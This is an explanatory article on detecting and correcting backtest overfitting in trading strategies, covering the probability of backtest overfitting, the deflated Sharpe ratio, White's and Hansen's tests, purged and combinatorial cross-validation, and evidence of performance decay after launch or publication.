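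The Sharpe ratios of 1.27 and 1.54 are well within sampling error of each other, so CSCV distinguished two backtests that an investor could hardly have told apart from these figures. But the planted effect was very strong. Holding for four of the favourable days each month earns one daily standard deviation on average, and the standard deviation of the monthly return is twice that. The true annual Sharpe ratio is therefore about 0.5 × √12, or 1.7, which few real strategies achieve. Elsewhere in the paper, Bailey and colleagues suggest that a customary approach would be to reject models with a PBO above 5%, a standard by which an investor would have rejected even this rule.

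### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The DSR starts from the winner's Sharpe ratio. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The formula is

DSR = Z( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Z(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. Skew measures how lopsided the returns are and kurt (kurtosis) how often extreme returns occur. They equal 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. SR₀ is the luck threshold:

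SR₀ = √V × E[max]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, and E[max] is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

Suppose a strategy has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns. The analyst chose it from 100 trials whose annualised ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5. For 100 trials, E[max] is 2.53, so the luck threshold is 0.5 × 2.53, or about 1.27.

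The formula uses daily values. Five years of 252 trading days make T 1,260, and dividing by √252 converts the observed ratio of 1.5 to 0.0945 and the threshold, SR₀, to 0.0797. Multiplying the difference, 0.0148, by √1,259 gives 0.525, and dividing by the denominator of 1.002 gives 0.524. The DSR is therefore Z(0.524), or 0.70. Without deflation, SR₀ would be zero and the result would be above 0.999. To reach a DSR of 0.95 after 100 trials, the strategy would need an observed annualized ratio of about 2.0.

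In this example, the number of trials matters much more than the shape of the returns. If the strategy had a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, which means frequent large losses, the DSR would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) found a similar contrast for a strategy that bets on the price gap between PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares. The best of 901 versions had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28, or 0.281 after adjusting for the shape of the returns. Its DSR was 0.423, and a value below 0.5 means that its Sharpe ratio didn't reach the luck threshold.

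Strictly, the DSR is a confidence level, although people often describe it as the probability that the true Sharpe ratio exceeds the luck threshold. A DSR of 0.70 means that a strategy whose true ratio was exactly at the threshold of 1.27 would have shown a ratio below 1.5 in 70% of samples. López de Prado and colleagues list a similar confusion, between a p-value and the probability that an investment works, as a common error.

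An estimate of the winner's true ratio makes the difference clear. The James–Stein method, as *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* applies it, multiplies the winner's distance from the average trial by

1 − (N − 2) × noise variance / sum of squared deviations from the average

Over five years the noise variance is about 0.2. If the 100 trials are independent, the factor is 1 − (98 × 0.2)/(99 × 0.25), or 0.21. With an average ratio of zero across the trials, the winner's estimated true ratio is 0.31. If the true ratios are roughly normally distributed, the strategy probably has some merit, but its true ratio is almost certainly below 1.27.

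### Lowering the threshold

The luck threshold depends on the spread of the trials' results, so an analyst can manipulate it. Gençay (2026) proved in *Can a search hold its own bar?* that adding a mediocre trial usually lowers the threshold. A new trial whose Sharpe ratio equals the average adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations but increases the number of trials, N, so the standard deviation shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2N). The expected maximum grows by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N), which is smaller once there are more than a few trials.

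Suppose the analyst in the worked example adds 100 more trials, each with a Sharpe ratio equal to the average of the first 100. The standard deviation of Sharpe ratios across trials falls from 0.50 to 0.35, while E[max] rises only from 2.53 to 2.77. The luck threshold therefore drops from 1.27 to 0.98, and the DSR climbs from 0.70 to 0.88. The evidence looks stronger even though the winner is no better and the analyst has run twice as many trials.

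Gençay proposes setting a minimum variance before the search begins, or never letting the threshold fall. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* avoids the problem by replacing the measured variance with Lo's sampling variance for a single Sharpe ratio. The reason was practical, since most of its recorded trials produced statistics other than Sharpe ratios. In the worked example, this version gives a DSR of 0.79, and the 100 extra trials lower it to 0.72, as they should. However, it ignores correlation, so it can be too strict when the trials are nearly identical.

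PBO is vulnerable to this kind of search too. Bailey and colleagues call it a gross misuse to let CSCV guide the choice of strategy, because a search for low PBO will eventually find a set of trials whose PBO is low by chance. An investor can reduce both risks by fixing the list of trials and the calculation method before seeing any results.

### The Reality Check and Hansen's test

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, addressed the problem with an adjusted p-value. The null hypothesis is that even the best strategy has no true advantage over a benchmark, such as buying and holding the index. The test runs as follows:

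1. Subtract the benchmark's daily return from each strategy's return, and record the highest average difference among the strategies.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one, using the same days for every strategy.
3. Compute each strategy's average difference in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one, so that every strategy has a true advantage of zero. Record the highest result.
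4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose highest result is at least as large as the real one.

Each artificial history uses the same days for all strategies, which preserves the correlations between them, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate an effective number of trials. Drawing whole blocks of days preserves most short-term patterns. White also describes a version that estimates the correlations and then simulates draws from a normal distribution with those correlations.

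The Reality Check can give a very different impression from the DSR. If all 100 trials in the worked example were independent and worthless, each would have about a 0.04% chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, and the best of them would have about a 4% chance. With equally volatile strategies and cash as the benchmark, the Reality Check would give a p-value of roughly 0.04, which passes the usual 5% threshold. The DSR would be only 0.79, even with the smaller spread of 0.45 that pure noise would produce.

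The DSR is stricter because it subtracts the Sharpe ratio that the best trial would reach on average by luck, and then also allows for the full error of a single Sharpe ratio. But the best of 100 independent results varies less than half as much as a single result. If all the trials were worthless, only about one search in 700 would produce a winner with a DSR above 0.95. The difference shrinks as the trials become more alike, and it disappears when they are identical. A low DSR is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is worthless, especially if the trials were very different.

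Adding bad strategies can make the Reality Check miss a good one, which is the opposite of PBO's weakness. Suppose one strategy beats its benchmark by 10 percentage points a year for five years, with a volatility of 10% in the difference. Its standard error is 4.5 points, and its p-value is about 1.3% if it is tested alone. Then add 20 independent strategies that trail the benchmark by 40 points a year, with a volatility of 40%. Step 3 sets their true advantage to zero, and their volatility is so high that at least one of them will almost always gain more than 10 points a year by luck, which raises the p-value to more than 99%.

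Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) fixes this with two changes. First, it divides each strategy's average by its own standard error, so that volatile strategies no longer dominate the maximum. In the example, this reduces the p-value to about 23%. Second, it no longer assigns an advantage of zero to strategies that are clearly worse than the benchmark, meaning those more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below it, where n is the number of days. The cutoff for 1,260 days is about 2.0, and the 20 bad strategies are 2.2 standard errors below the benchmark. They therefore keep their poor averages and hardly ever produce the maximum, which returns the p-value to about 1.3%.

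Hansen's test is therefore the better choice when a search includes many poor strategies, which most searches do. It is still narrower than PBO, because a small p-value suggests only that at least one strategy beats the benchmark. The analyst may not have picked the best strategy, or even an above-average one.

### Missing trials and flawed inputs

None of these methods can correct for trials that the analyst leaves out. If the analyst in the worked example reports only 10 of the 100 trials and their standard deviation is still 0.5, the luck threshold drops to 0.79 and the DSR rises from 0.70 to 0.94.

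Bailey and colleagues warn that hiding trials also leads CSCV to underestimate overfitting, but the effect depends on which trials the analyst hides. Suppose the analyst tests 100 worthless strategies and keeps only the ten with the highest Sharpe ratios over the full sample. Those ten have similar full-sample Sharpe ratios, so a strategy that did well in one half of the sample tends to have done worse in the other. This pushes the PBO well above 50%, much as re-centring does. To get a low PBO, the analyst would instead keep the winner and hide its closest rivals.

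The relevant trials may also include those run by other people. White notes that a test can account for earlier researchers' searches only if it includes the results of the models they tried. Sullivan, Timmermann and White's *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* therefore expands the 26 trading rules of Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron into a much broader set before applying the Reality Check to 100 years of daily data on the Dow Jones Industrial Average. An outsider has to guess which rules belong in such a set, because traders rarely publish the ones they abandoned.

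Even with a complete record, analysts disagree about what to count when each trial builds on the results of earlier ones. Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final result of each guided search in the CSCV matrix. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of strategies discovered by language models, includes every recorded trial as a column. Early attempts are usually poorer than final ones, so including them tends to lower the median and therefore the PBO. Leaving them out creates a different problem, because the search used the whole history to reach its final results, so no block is truly out-of-sample.

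The methods also don't detect errors in the simulated returns. If a backtest leaves out trading costs or uses information from the future, its profits may be large and consistent in every block, which produces a low PBO and a high DSR. For example, a strategy deliberately given future prices passes both tests. CSCV also can't test a strategy in market regimes that don't appear in the data.

Backtesting software can cause errors even when the strategy contains no mistake. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs. To check for this, an analyst should run the selected strategy in a second program before calculating a PBO or DSR.

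## How should a machine-learning trading model be validated?

PBO and DSR take the returns of each trial as given. If a strategy uses a model that learns from data, the analyst must first produce those returns by training the model on one part of the history and testing it on another. A careless split can show profits that no trader could have earned. Marcos López de Prado, a fund researcher who co-wrote the papers on PBO and DSR, set out influential rules for training and testing such models in *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018).

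The model learns from examples. Each example pairs features, such as the 10-day and 50-day average prices on a given day, with a label that records what happened next, such as the return over the following three days.

### How overlapping labels leak

In standard k-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the examples, divides them into k groups called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. This works well when the examples are independent, as with blood samples from unrelated patients. But if each label covers three days, Monday's and Tuesday's labels share two of their three daily returns, and features such as moving averages are almost the same on both days. A model trained on Monday and tested on Tuesday can score well by repeating Monday's label, even if its features predict nothing.

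Keeping the days in order and testing on whole blocks confines the problem to the edges of each block. In this timeline, the model makes a forecast at the close of each day and the test block is days 5 to 8:

| Day of forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5–8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days whose returns enter the label | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–6 | 5–7 | 6–11 | 10–12 | 11–13 | 12–14 | 13–15 | 14–16 |
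| Use | train | train | purge | purge | test | purge | purge | embargo | embargo | train |

The test labels depend on returns from day 6 to day 11. Purging removes every training example whose label uses any of those returns, so days 3, 4, 9 and 10 are dropped. An embargo then removes a few more examples after the test block, such as day 11, whose label uses none of those returns but whose moving averages still contain returns from the test period. *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (López de Prado, 2017) argues that no embargo is needed before the test block, because a trader would already have known those earlier outcomes when the test began.

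López de Prado also recommends labels that cover varying lengths of time. His triple-barrier method labels each trade by whether it first reaches a profit target, a loss limit or a time limit. The analyst then has to purge using each label's actual end date, since no single number of days fits them all.

López de Prado suggests an embargo of about 1% of the observations. That is 5 days for two years of daily data, 25 days for ten years and about 100 days for forty, even though how long market data stay correlated doesn't depend on the length of the sample. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) proposes a more sensible rule, in which the gap is the label length plus two to three times the half-life of the autocorrelation in the data. With three-day labels and a half-life of 20 days, the gap would be 43 to 63 days.

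Li also measured the leak on 3,000 random returns, using labels that covered 20 days and a model that copies the label of the most similar training day. The true correlation between forecast and outcome was zero. The estimated correlation was 0.318 with shuffled five-fold cross-validation, 0.004 with five unshuffled blocks, and 0.000 with purged blocks, so nearly all the improvement came from not shuffling.

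Purging added little because each block was 600 days long, so only about 7% of the test days were within 20 days of an edge. With 60-day blocks, two-thirds of the test days would be that close. Purging therefore matters most when labels are long relative to the blocks, which is also when it removes the most training data.

The size of the leak also depends on the model. Nikolopoulos forecast the daily volatility of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, with a simple linear method called the lasso. Random cross-validation gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.212, and a test in time order gave 0.211. The scores come from different test data, so the comparison is rough. But a small gap is plausible, because a linear model can't memorise individual days the way Li's nearest-neighbour model can, and one-day labels don't overlap.

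Overlapping labels also reduce the amount of independent information in the data, and purging doesn't fix this. If every day's label covers ten days, each daily return enters ten labels, and 2,520 examples hold roughly as much information as 252 non-overlapping ones. López de Prado proposes weighting each example based on the returns it doesn't share with others.

### Fifteen splits and five paths

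Purged k-fold cross-validation tests each day once, so it produces one simulated track record. López de Prado's combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) produces several. Suppose an analyst divides six years of data into six one-year groups and holds out two at a time. There are 15 ways to choose the two, so the analyst trains the model 15 times, purging and embargoing around each test group. This produces 30 one-year tests, five for each year. The analyst can combine them into five complete six-year backtests, called paths, each using one test of every year.

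The cells below show which two groups the analyst held out to obtain each forecast:

| Path | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 6 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 6 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 6 |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 6 |
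| 5 | 1 and 6 | 2 and 6 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |

Holding out k of N groups produces k/N times as many paths as splits. With 16 groups and eight held out, there are 6,435 paths. CPCV resembles CSCV, the procedure that estimates PBO, but CPCV retrains the model for every split, whereas CSCV only rearranges existing returns.

CPCV gives a distribution of Sharpe ratios instead of a single estimate, which López de Prado considers a key advantage. All five paths cover the same six years of market returns and differ only in the data used to train the model, so his description of them as scenarios overstates how different they are. A fixed rule with nothing to train would produce five identical paths. The spread between paths therefore shows how sensitive the model is to its training data, but it is little help in judging how lucky those six years were. The standard error of a six-year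 Sharpe ratio is still about 0.4, however many paths there are.

### The case for and against walk-forward tests

A walk-forward test repeatedly trains the model on the past and evaluates it on the period that follows. With the same six years, the analyst might train on years 1 and 2 and test on year 3, then train on years 1 to 3 and test on year 4, and so on. This is an expanding window, whereas a rolling window would drop the oldest year each time. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) calls walk-forward testing the industry standard for realistic simulation. The open-source portfolio library *skfolio* (2025) includes both walk-forward testing and CPCV.

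López de Prado accepts that a walk-forward test has a clear historical meaning and, with proper purging, avoids leakage. But he objects that it tests only one path, which is easy to overfit, that its result depends on the order of events, and that its early decisions rest on little data.

To illustrate the second objection, he imagines a model that starts learning from the S&P 500 in January 2007. The mix of rallies and sell-offs up to March 2009 teaches it to be neutral, and then the long rally teaches it to buy. The same data run backwards from 2017 would show a long rally followed by a crash, and the results would be very different. He adds that if using future data to test on the past gave a model an unfair advantage, backward tests would systematically outperform forward ones, and he says they don't.

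The main reason to test in time order is that markets change, which this last argument does not address. Li points out that ordinary statistical leakage is symmetric in time, so there is no reason to expect backward tests to do better in a stable market. But a model trained on 2009 to 2017 and tested on 2008 uses information about post-crisis prices that no trader had in 2008. CPCV routinely tests models on periods that come before some of their training data. In the example with six groups, only six of the 30 tested groups come entirely after their training data.

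Li proves that no split avoids the trade-off if training data must precede test data. Suppose the first test day comes after p days of history. The model for that day can train on at most p days, and the tests can cover at most the remaining days, so the smallest training share and the tested share add up to at most 100%. If an analyst with ten years of data wants every model to train on at least four years, the tests can cover only six. CPCV with six groups trains on about two-thirds of the data and tests all of it, for a total of 167%. In at least one split, then, training data from after a test day must amount to about two-thirds of the whole history.

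An embargo doesn't solve this. It leaves a gap between the test period and later training data, which is enough if the effects of past events fade quickly and the market is otherwise stable, but a new regime may last for years. Li therefore recommends purged k-fold or CPCV for comparing and tuning models when the market can credibly be assumed stable, and walk-forward testing for estimating live performance or when the market may have changed. In a stable market, the walk-forward estimate tends to be pessimistic because most of its models train on less data than the final one. It may also favour simple models, which need fewer examples.

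An analyst who uses a walk-forward test should look at the result for each period as well as the average. Deep and colleagues tested five trading patterns on 100 US stocks over 34 successive periods from 2015 to 2024. The system earned 0.55% a year, with a p-value of 0.34. It made money on average in the volatile years from 2020 and lost slightly before then, so a test of only the last five years would have made the strategy look better.

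In *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026), two neural networks slightly beat a forecast of no change in the second half of 2024, with an R² of just under 0.5%. Both did worse than that forecast in each half of 2025. The larger network's R² fell to −2.4% in the second half of that year, when prices were much harder to predict. The early gains were well within sampling error, and each half-year window had only about 120 trading days.

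### A comparison on synthetic markets

Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024), in *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*, compared k-fold, purged k-fold, CPCV and walk-forward testing on simulated prices. The simulations included randomly changing volatility, sudden jumps, short explosive trends and regime switches. They judged the methods mainly by PBO and the DSR test statistic. CPCV did best on both, and walk-forward testing did worst. Ordinary and purged k-fold did about equally well, which fits Li's result for long unshuffled blocks.

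The simulation probably favours CPCV. A regime-switching model draws from a fixed set of regimes, so calm and turbulent periods recur with the same properties. Later data is therefore as good a guide to a test period as earlier data, and CPCV benefits from using both. The walk-forward test uses only earlier data, which has no advantage here because no new regimes appear in the simulated market.

The choice of criteria may also favor CPCV. CPCV averages over many more tests, so its performance measurements are less noisy and its choice among strategies is more stable. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimate matches what a trader would earn. A more demanding simulation would introduce a new regime late in the history and compare each method's estimate with the model's actual profit when that regime first appears. A walk-forward test includes periods when the model has not yet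 been trained on the new regime, whereas most CPCV splits would train on one part of the regime and test on another.

Deep et al. and Li both cite this comparison, but neither replicates it. Deep et al. ran only a walk-forward test, and Li's experiment on noise includes neither CPCV nor regimes. The evidence supports using CPCV to choose among models in a stable market, but it doesn't establish that CPCV predicts live performance better.

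### Errors that survive a correct split

Even a perfect split between training and test data doesn't help if the features or simulated trades use future information. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the effect in *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) by adding one timing error at a time to otherwise identical walk-forward tests. They used 439 US and 186 Chinese stocks, six types of model, and test years from 2016 to 2024. Without the added errors, the Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.20 to 0.93.

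Two errors greatly inflated backtest results. One was to compute rolling averages from days after the trading decision as well as before it. For a simple linear model on US stocks with a five-day horizon, this raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.68 to about 20. The other was to choose trades using a day's high, low, close and volume, then execute them at that day's opening price, which raised the ratio to about 22.

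The other three errors were scaling the features with statistics from the whole sample, linking related stocks using future correlations, and trading at the same closing price that generated the signal. These usually changed the Sharpe ratio by less than 0.3. They may be more dangerous in practice because people could mistake an increase from 0.5 to 0.8 for a real improvement, whereas nobody would believe a ratio of 20.

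Timing errors can also change which strategy looks best. In *QuantCortex*, Chan and Lee (2026) kept the portfolio decisions fixed but credited each new portfolio with the return from just before the trade was possible. This made some strategies look better and others worse, and could reverse their ranking.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a simple check for errors that let a model use future data. They altered the data after a decision date and reran the model. The forecasts from the correct version stayed the same, while those based on two-sided averages, which include later data, changed. An analyst can apply the same check to any workflow without knowing where the error is.

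### Running the whole workflow on noise

Nikolopoulos proposes a broader check called a falsification audit. The analyst runs the entire workflow, from preparing the data to placing simulated trades, on artificial markets where no genuine profit is possible. If the workflow shows a profit there, the analyst rejects it before considering its results on real data.

The first of the five artificial markets is random noise. The second switches between calm and volatile states. The third has volatility that rises and fades gradually, which can expose workflows that mistake volatility for direction. In the fourth, a single common factor drives all returns, so apparent skill is only exposure to that factor. The fifth adds the bounce between buying and selling prices, which makes recorded prices look predictable even though nobody could profit from the pattern with properly executed trades.

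As Nikolopoulos states it, the decision rule would pass a workflow that uses future data about as often as a sound one. The analyst runs the workflow many times on each artificial market, finds the result that only 1% of runs exceed, and rejects the workflow if its observed result on that market is higher. But a workflow that uses future data will have high results in all of those runs, which raises its own threshold. The analyst should instead measure how often the workflow's t-statistic exceeds 1.96 in absolute value, and compare that share with the 5% expected by chance. Nikolopoulos reports this share in his simulations.

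Those simulations show that a walk-forward test protects well against selection if the analyst uses it only once. After a search through 400 unrelated signals, all the winners passed the 1.96 threshold in-sample, but only 6.6% passed it on later data, slightly more than the expected 5%.

The test is much weaker at finding real but rare effects. Nikolopoulos simulated ten years of returns in which a large daily move tended to continue the next day, and kept the last 40% of the data for testing. When a tenth of any move larger than one standard deviation carried over, the test detected the effect 64% of the time. When a quarter carried over, but only for moves larger than three standard deviations, it detected the effect 6.5% of the time, barely above chance. Moves that large should occur on only about three of the 1,008 test days. A strategy designed for crashes can therefore fail this kind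 of test even if it works.

The paper's abstract says that many apparent findings turn out to be artefacts, but only one of his three applications to real data clearly showed one. In that case, a deep-learning model for the SPY fund traded on 69% of calm days and 89% of volatile days, as if it had recognised opportunities in turbulent markets. But it also traded more when volatility was high on artificial data with no predictable direction. Its return on SPY was 0.39% a year above that of holding the fund, with a p-value of 0.93.

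In the second application, a linear model chose among 25 portfolios of US stocks from 1991 to 2025. Exposure to the market, small companies and cheap companies did not fully explain its profits, since the t-statistic fell only from 3.15 to 2.71 after Nikolopoulos adjusted for those three factors. He did not adjust for momentum, another well-known source of returns. In the third application, the volatility forecast, random and time-ordered validation performed almost equally well.

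The audit should catch the two large errors that Zhang and colleagues found, provided the artificial data includes opening and closing prices. It can't catch errors in the real data, such as a stock list that leaves out bankrupt companies. An analyst could also adjust a workflow until it passes, so Nikolopoulos recommends that the auditor keep the final settings of the artificial markets secret.

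### Keeping the backtest out of the research

Every method in this section stops protecting against overfitting if the analyst uses the result to improve the model and then tests again. López de Prado writes in *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* that a backtest should be used to discard bad models, not to improve them. He also stresses in his 2017 paper that repeating a walk-forward test on the same data leads to false discoveries.

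He wants researchers to study feature importance instead, which means measuring how much each feature contributes to the forecasts. They can then check whether a feature matters only in certain conditions or also works for related assets, and develop an explanation to test on independent data. Independent data is essential because an analyst who picks the most important features using the whole history and then backtests on that history has still used the test data for selection, just at an earlier step.

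Robert Arnott, Campbell Harvey and Harry Markowitz wrote a research protocol as a list of questions. Alpha Architect's *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2018), a summary of their paper, links the renewed danger of data mining to the huge increase in affordable computing power. Researchers following the protocol ask whether the economic reason for a strategy existed before the research began, whether they recorded every model and variable they tried, and whether they chose the data and its transformations in advance. They also ask whether they modified the model after seeing out-of-sample results, whether a simpler model would do, and whether crowding or structural change could hurt the strategy.

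As part of their protocol, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz want firms to reward good research even when the strategy fails, because rewarding only winning backtests encourages researchers to keep searching until they find one. They also hold that only live trading provides a true out-of-sample test, because researchers already know roughly what happened in the past. An analyst who knows that technology stocks did well can favour them without running any trials.

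Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework*, offer a more mechanical procedure, developed at their own trading laboratory. They keep only parameter settings whose in-sample Sharpe ratio is at least 90% of the best, and discard those whose performance collapses after a small change. The remaining settings go through a walk-forward test with purged gaps and pass marks fixed in advance. Finally, they lock all parameters and test on held-back data.

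The fixed pass marks and the locked test are useful, but the search for stable settings protects less against overfitting than it seems to. Neighbouring settings make nearly the same trades, so when one profits by chance, the others tend to as well. Checking for stability helps to rule out settings that depend on one or two trades, but it can't distinguish a real effect from a pattern in the noise that several similar rules happened to fit.

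Li advises combining the two approaches to splitting the data. The analyst tunes and compares models with purged cross-validation on the earlier part of the history, then runs the chosen model once on a later period that was not used in any choice. If the model fails, the analyst should discard it.

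## How much worse do strategies perform after their backtests?

The proof that overfitting is easy does not show how often it happens. Bailey and colleagues suspect that it is common, both in academic journals and among practitioners, because authors almost never report how many trials they ran. But they did not survey how strategies performed after their backtests, and they acknowledge that the amount of overfitting in published work is unknown. Other researchers have directly measured the decline in performance in amateur algorithms, bank products and academic research.

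### Algorithms and bank products

Quantopian was a website where members wrote trading algorithms and tested them on historical prices. Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of out-of-sample data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

Noise accounts for part of that weak relationship. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months is 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing every true ratio would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose developers had run more backtests, which is better evidence of overfitting.

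Investment banks sell rules-based strategies, known as alternative beta, that try to earn returns from sources such as value (buying cheap assets), momentum (buying recent winners) and carry (holding assets that yield more than they cost to finance). Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their live records. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reports that the median fall in the Sharpe ratio was 73%, and that the backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives median ratios of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live.

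Only 18 of the 215 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtests. About half should have if the backtests had been unbiased and the markets unchanged. Another 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio, which is less surprising, because about a quarter would have had one over 4.6 years by chance even if every strategy's true ratio were 0.31.

The live records ran from 2005 to 2015, so the 2008–2009 crash could have caused some of the decline. MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), a post by researchers who helped develop the deflated Sharpe ratio, reports that the median decline was still 62% when Suhonen and co-authors compared only the three years before and after each launch. The post says this avoids the crash, but the three years after a 2007 launch would still include 2008.

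Banks also withdraw strategies that do badly, so a sample of surviving strategies understates the decline in performance. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that the Sharpe ratios of retired strategies fell by 90% after launch.

An investor who held many of these products may have done better than the median suggests. Suhonen and Lennkh later studied 349 bank strategies from 2008 to 2017. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, gives their overall Sharpe ratio as 0.88, though for equity strategies it was 0.21. The overall annual excess return was 0.80%, which implies a volatility of about 0.9%. That is very low for a single strategy, so the overall Sharpe ratio probably describes a mix of strategies whose gains and losses partly offset one another.

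*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) examined 1,726 strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025, using data from Liu's employer, an asset manager. Before trading costs, and with all returns rescaled to 10% volatility, the average strategy earned 4.1% a year in the twelve months before launch and 1.0% in the twelve months after. Volatility rose after launch for 49% of strategies, about what chance would produce, so the decline came from lower returns rather than higher risk.

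Liu argues that a marketed backtest mostly reflects how well the strategy's whole category was doing. Among strategies of the same type launched in the same year, those with pre-launch returns 10 percentage points higher earned 1.4 points more in their first live year. This advantage shrank to 0.3 points when Liu measured live returns relative to the average of similar strategies.

But these two figures use different units, because Liu rescaled live returns to 10% volatility for the first and left them unscaled for the second. For strategies with 2.5% volatility, this change alone would account for the entire three-quarters drop in the advantage. Comparing strategies of the same type and launch year also already removes much of the shared return. Liu reports that controlling for the benchmark's return left the first figure almost unchanged, which would be odd if shared returns explained that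 figure. The decline after launch is clear, but Liu's explanation is not well supported.

### Return predictors before and after publication

Academic research allows a more precise comparison because each paper has a known sample and publication date. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies. A predictor is a company characteristic, such as a low share price relative to assets, that is associated with higher or lower future stock returns. For most predictors, McLean and Pontiff simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

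These portfolios averaged 0.58% a month during the original samples. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The original researchers could not have fitted their predictors to later data, so any overfitting should show up as soon as the samples end. Some traders may also have learned of the results from early drafts, which would have reduced returns before publication too. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper bound on the effect of data mining, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research.

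That bound is imprecise. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put its standard error at around 10 percentage points. McLean and Pontiff estimated the two declines at only about 10% and 35% in a 2013 draft that covered 82 predictors. The bound also assumes that market conditions didn't favour the predictors after the samples ended, since favourable conditions would have hidden some of the overfitting.

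Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found a similar decline in risk-adjusted terms. They rebuilt 72 factors (the returns on portfolios of this kind) and kept the 60 with an in-sample Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3. The ratio fell by 43% on average after publication, and the expected decline was five percentage points larger for each later year of publication.

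Published predictors kept more of their performance than bank strategies did. One likely reason is that the original samples in McLean and Pontiff's study averaged 27 years, compared with 10.7 years for the bank backtests. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.19 over 27 years and 0.31 over 10.7 years, so luck could not inflate the published results as much. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* mentions a common rule of thumb, which is to cut a backtest's performance by half. That would have been roughly right for the published predictors but would have overestimated the later performance of the median bank strategy.

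### The dispute over published factors

Researchers disagree about how many of these factors were ever real. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false, and that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3 instead of the usual 2. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 predictors and found that 65% did not reach even the usual threshold. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, studied 153 factors in 93 countries and concluded that most of them replicate. Chen and Zimmermann say that nearly all of the published findings replicate.

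The choice of threshold explains part of the disagreement. Of the 207 predictors that Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt, 88% have a t-statistic above 2, but only 58% have one above 3. They used Harvey, Liu and Zhu's statistical model to calculate the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted predictors that have no real effect. It is about 9% with a threshold of 1.96, 5% with 2.3 and 1% with 3.0. In the same model, 81% of the predictors that pass 1.96 but miss 3.0 are real, so the higher threshold rejects many real predictors to exclude a few false ones. That may suit an investor who would lose a lot of money on a false predictor.

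Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the largest results. A worthless predictor has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of a t-statistic beyond 4 in either direction, yet 74 of the 207 predictors exceed 4. If trials were independent and their t-statistics normally distributed, researchers would have needed more than a million trials to find 74 such results by luck.

Another choice is how much weight to give small companies. Many studies weight every stock equally, so tiny companies strongly influence the result because there are so many of them. Hou, Xue and Zhang weighted stocks by market value and limited the influence of the smallest. Chen and Zimmermann report that adjusting for how easily stocks trade reduces returns by about 30%. A predictor that works mainly in tiny companies may be real, but a large fund can't make much money from it because its own trades would move the prices.

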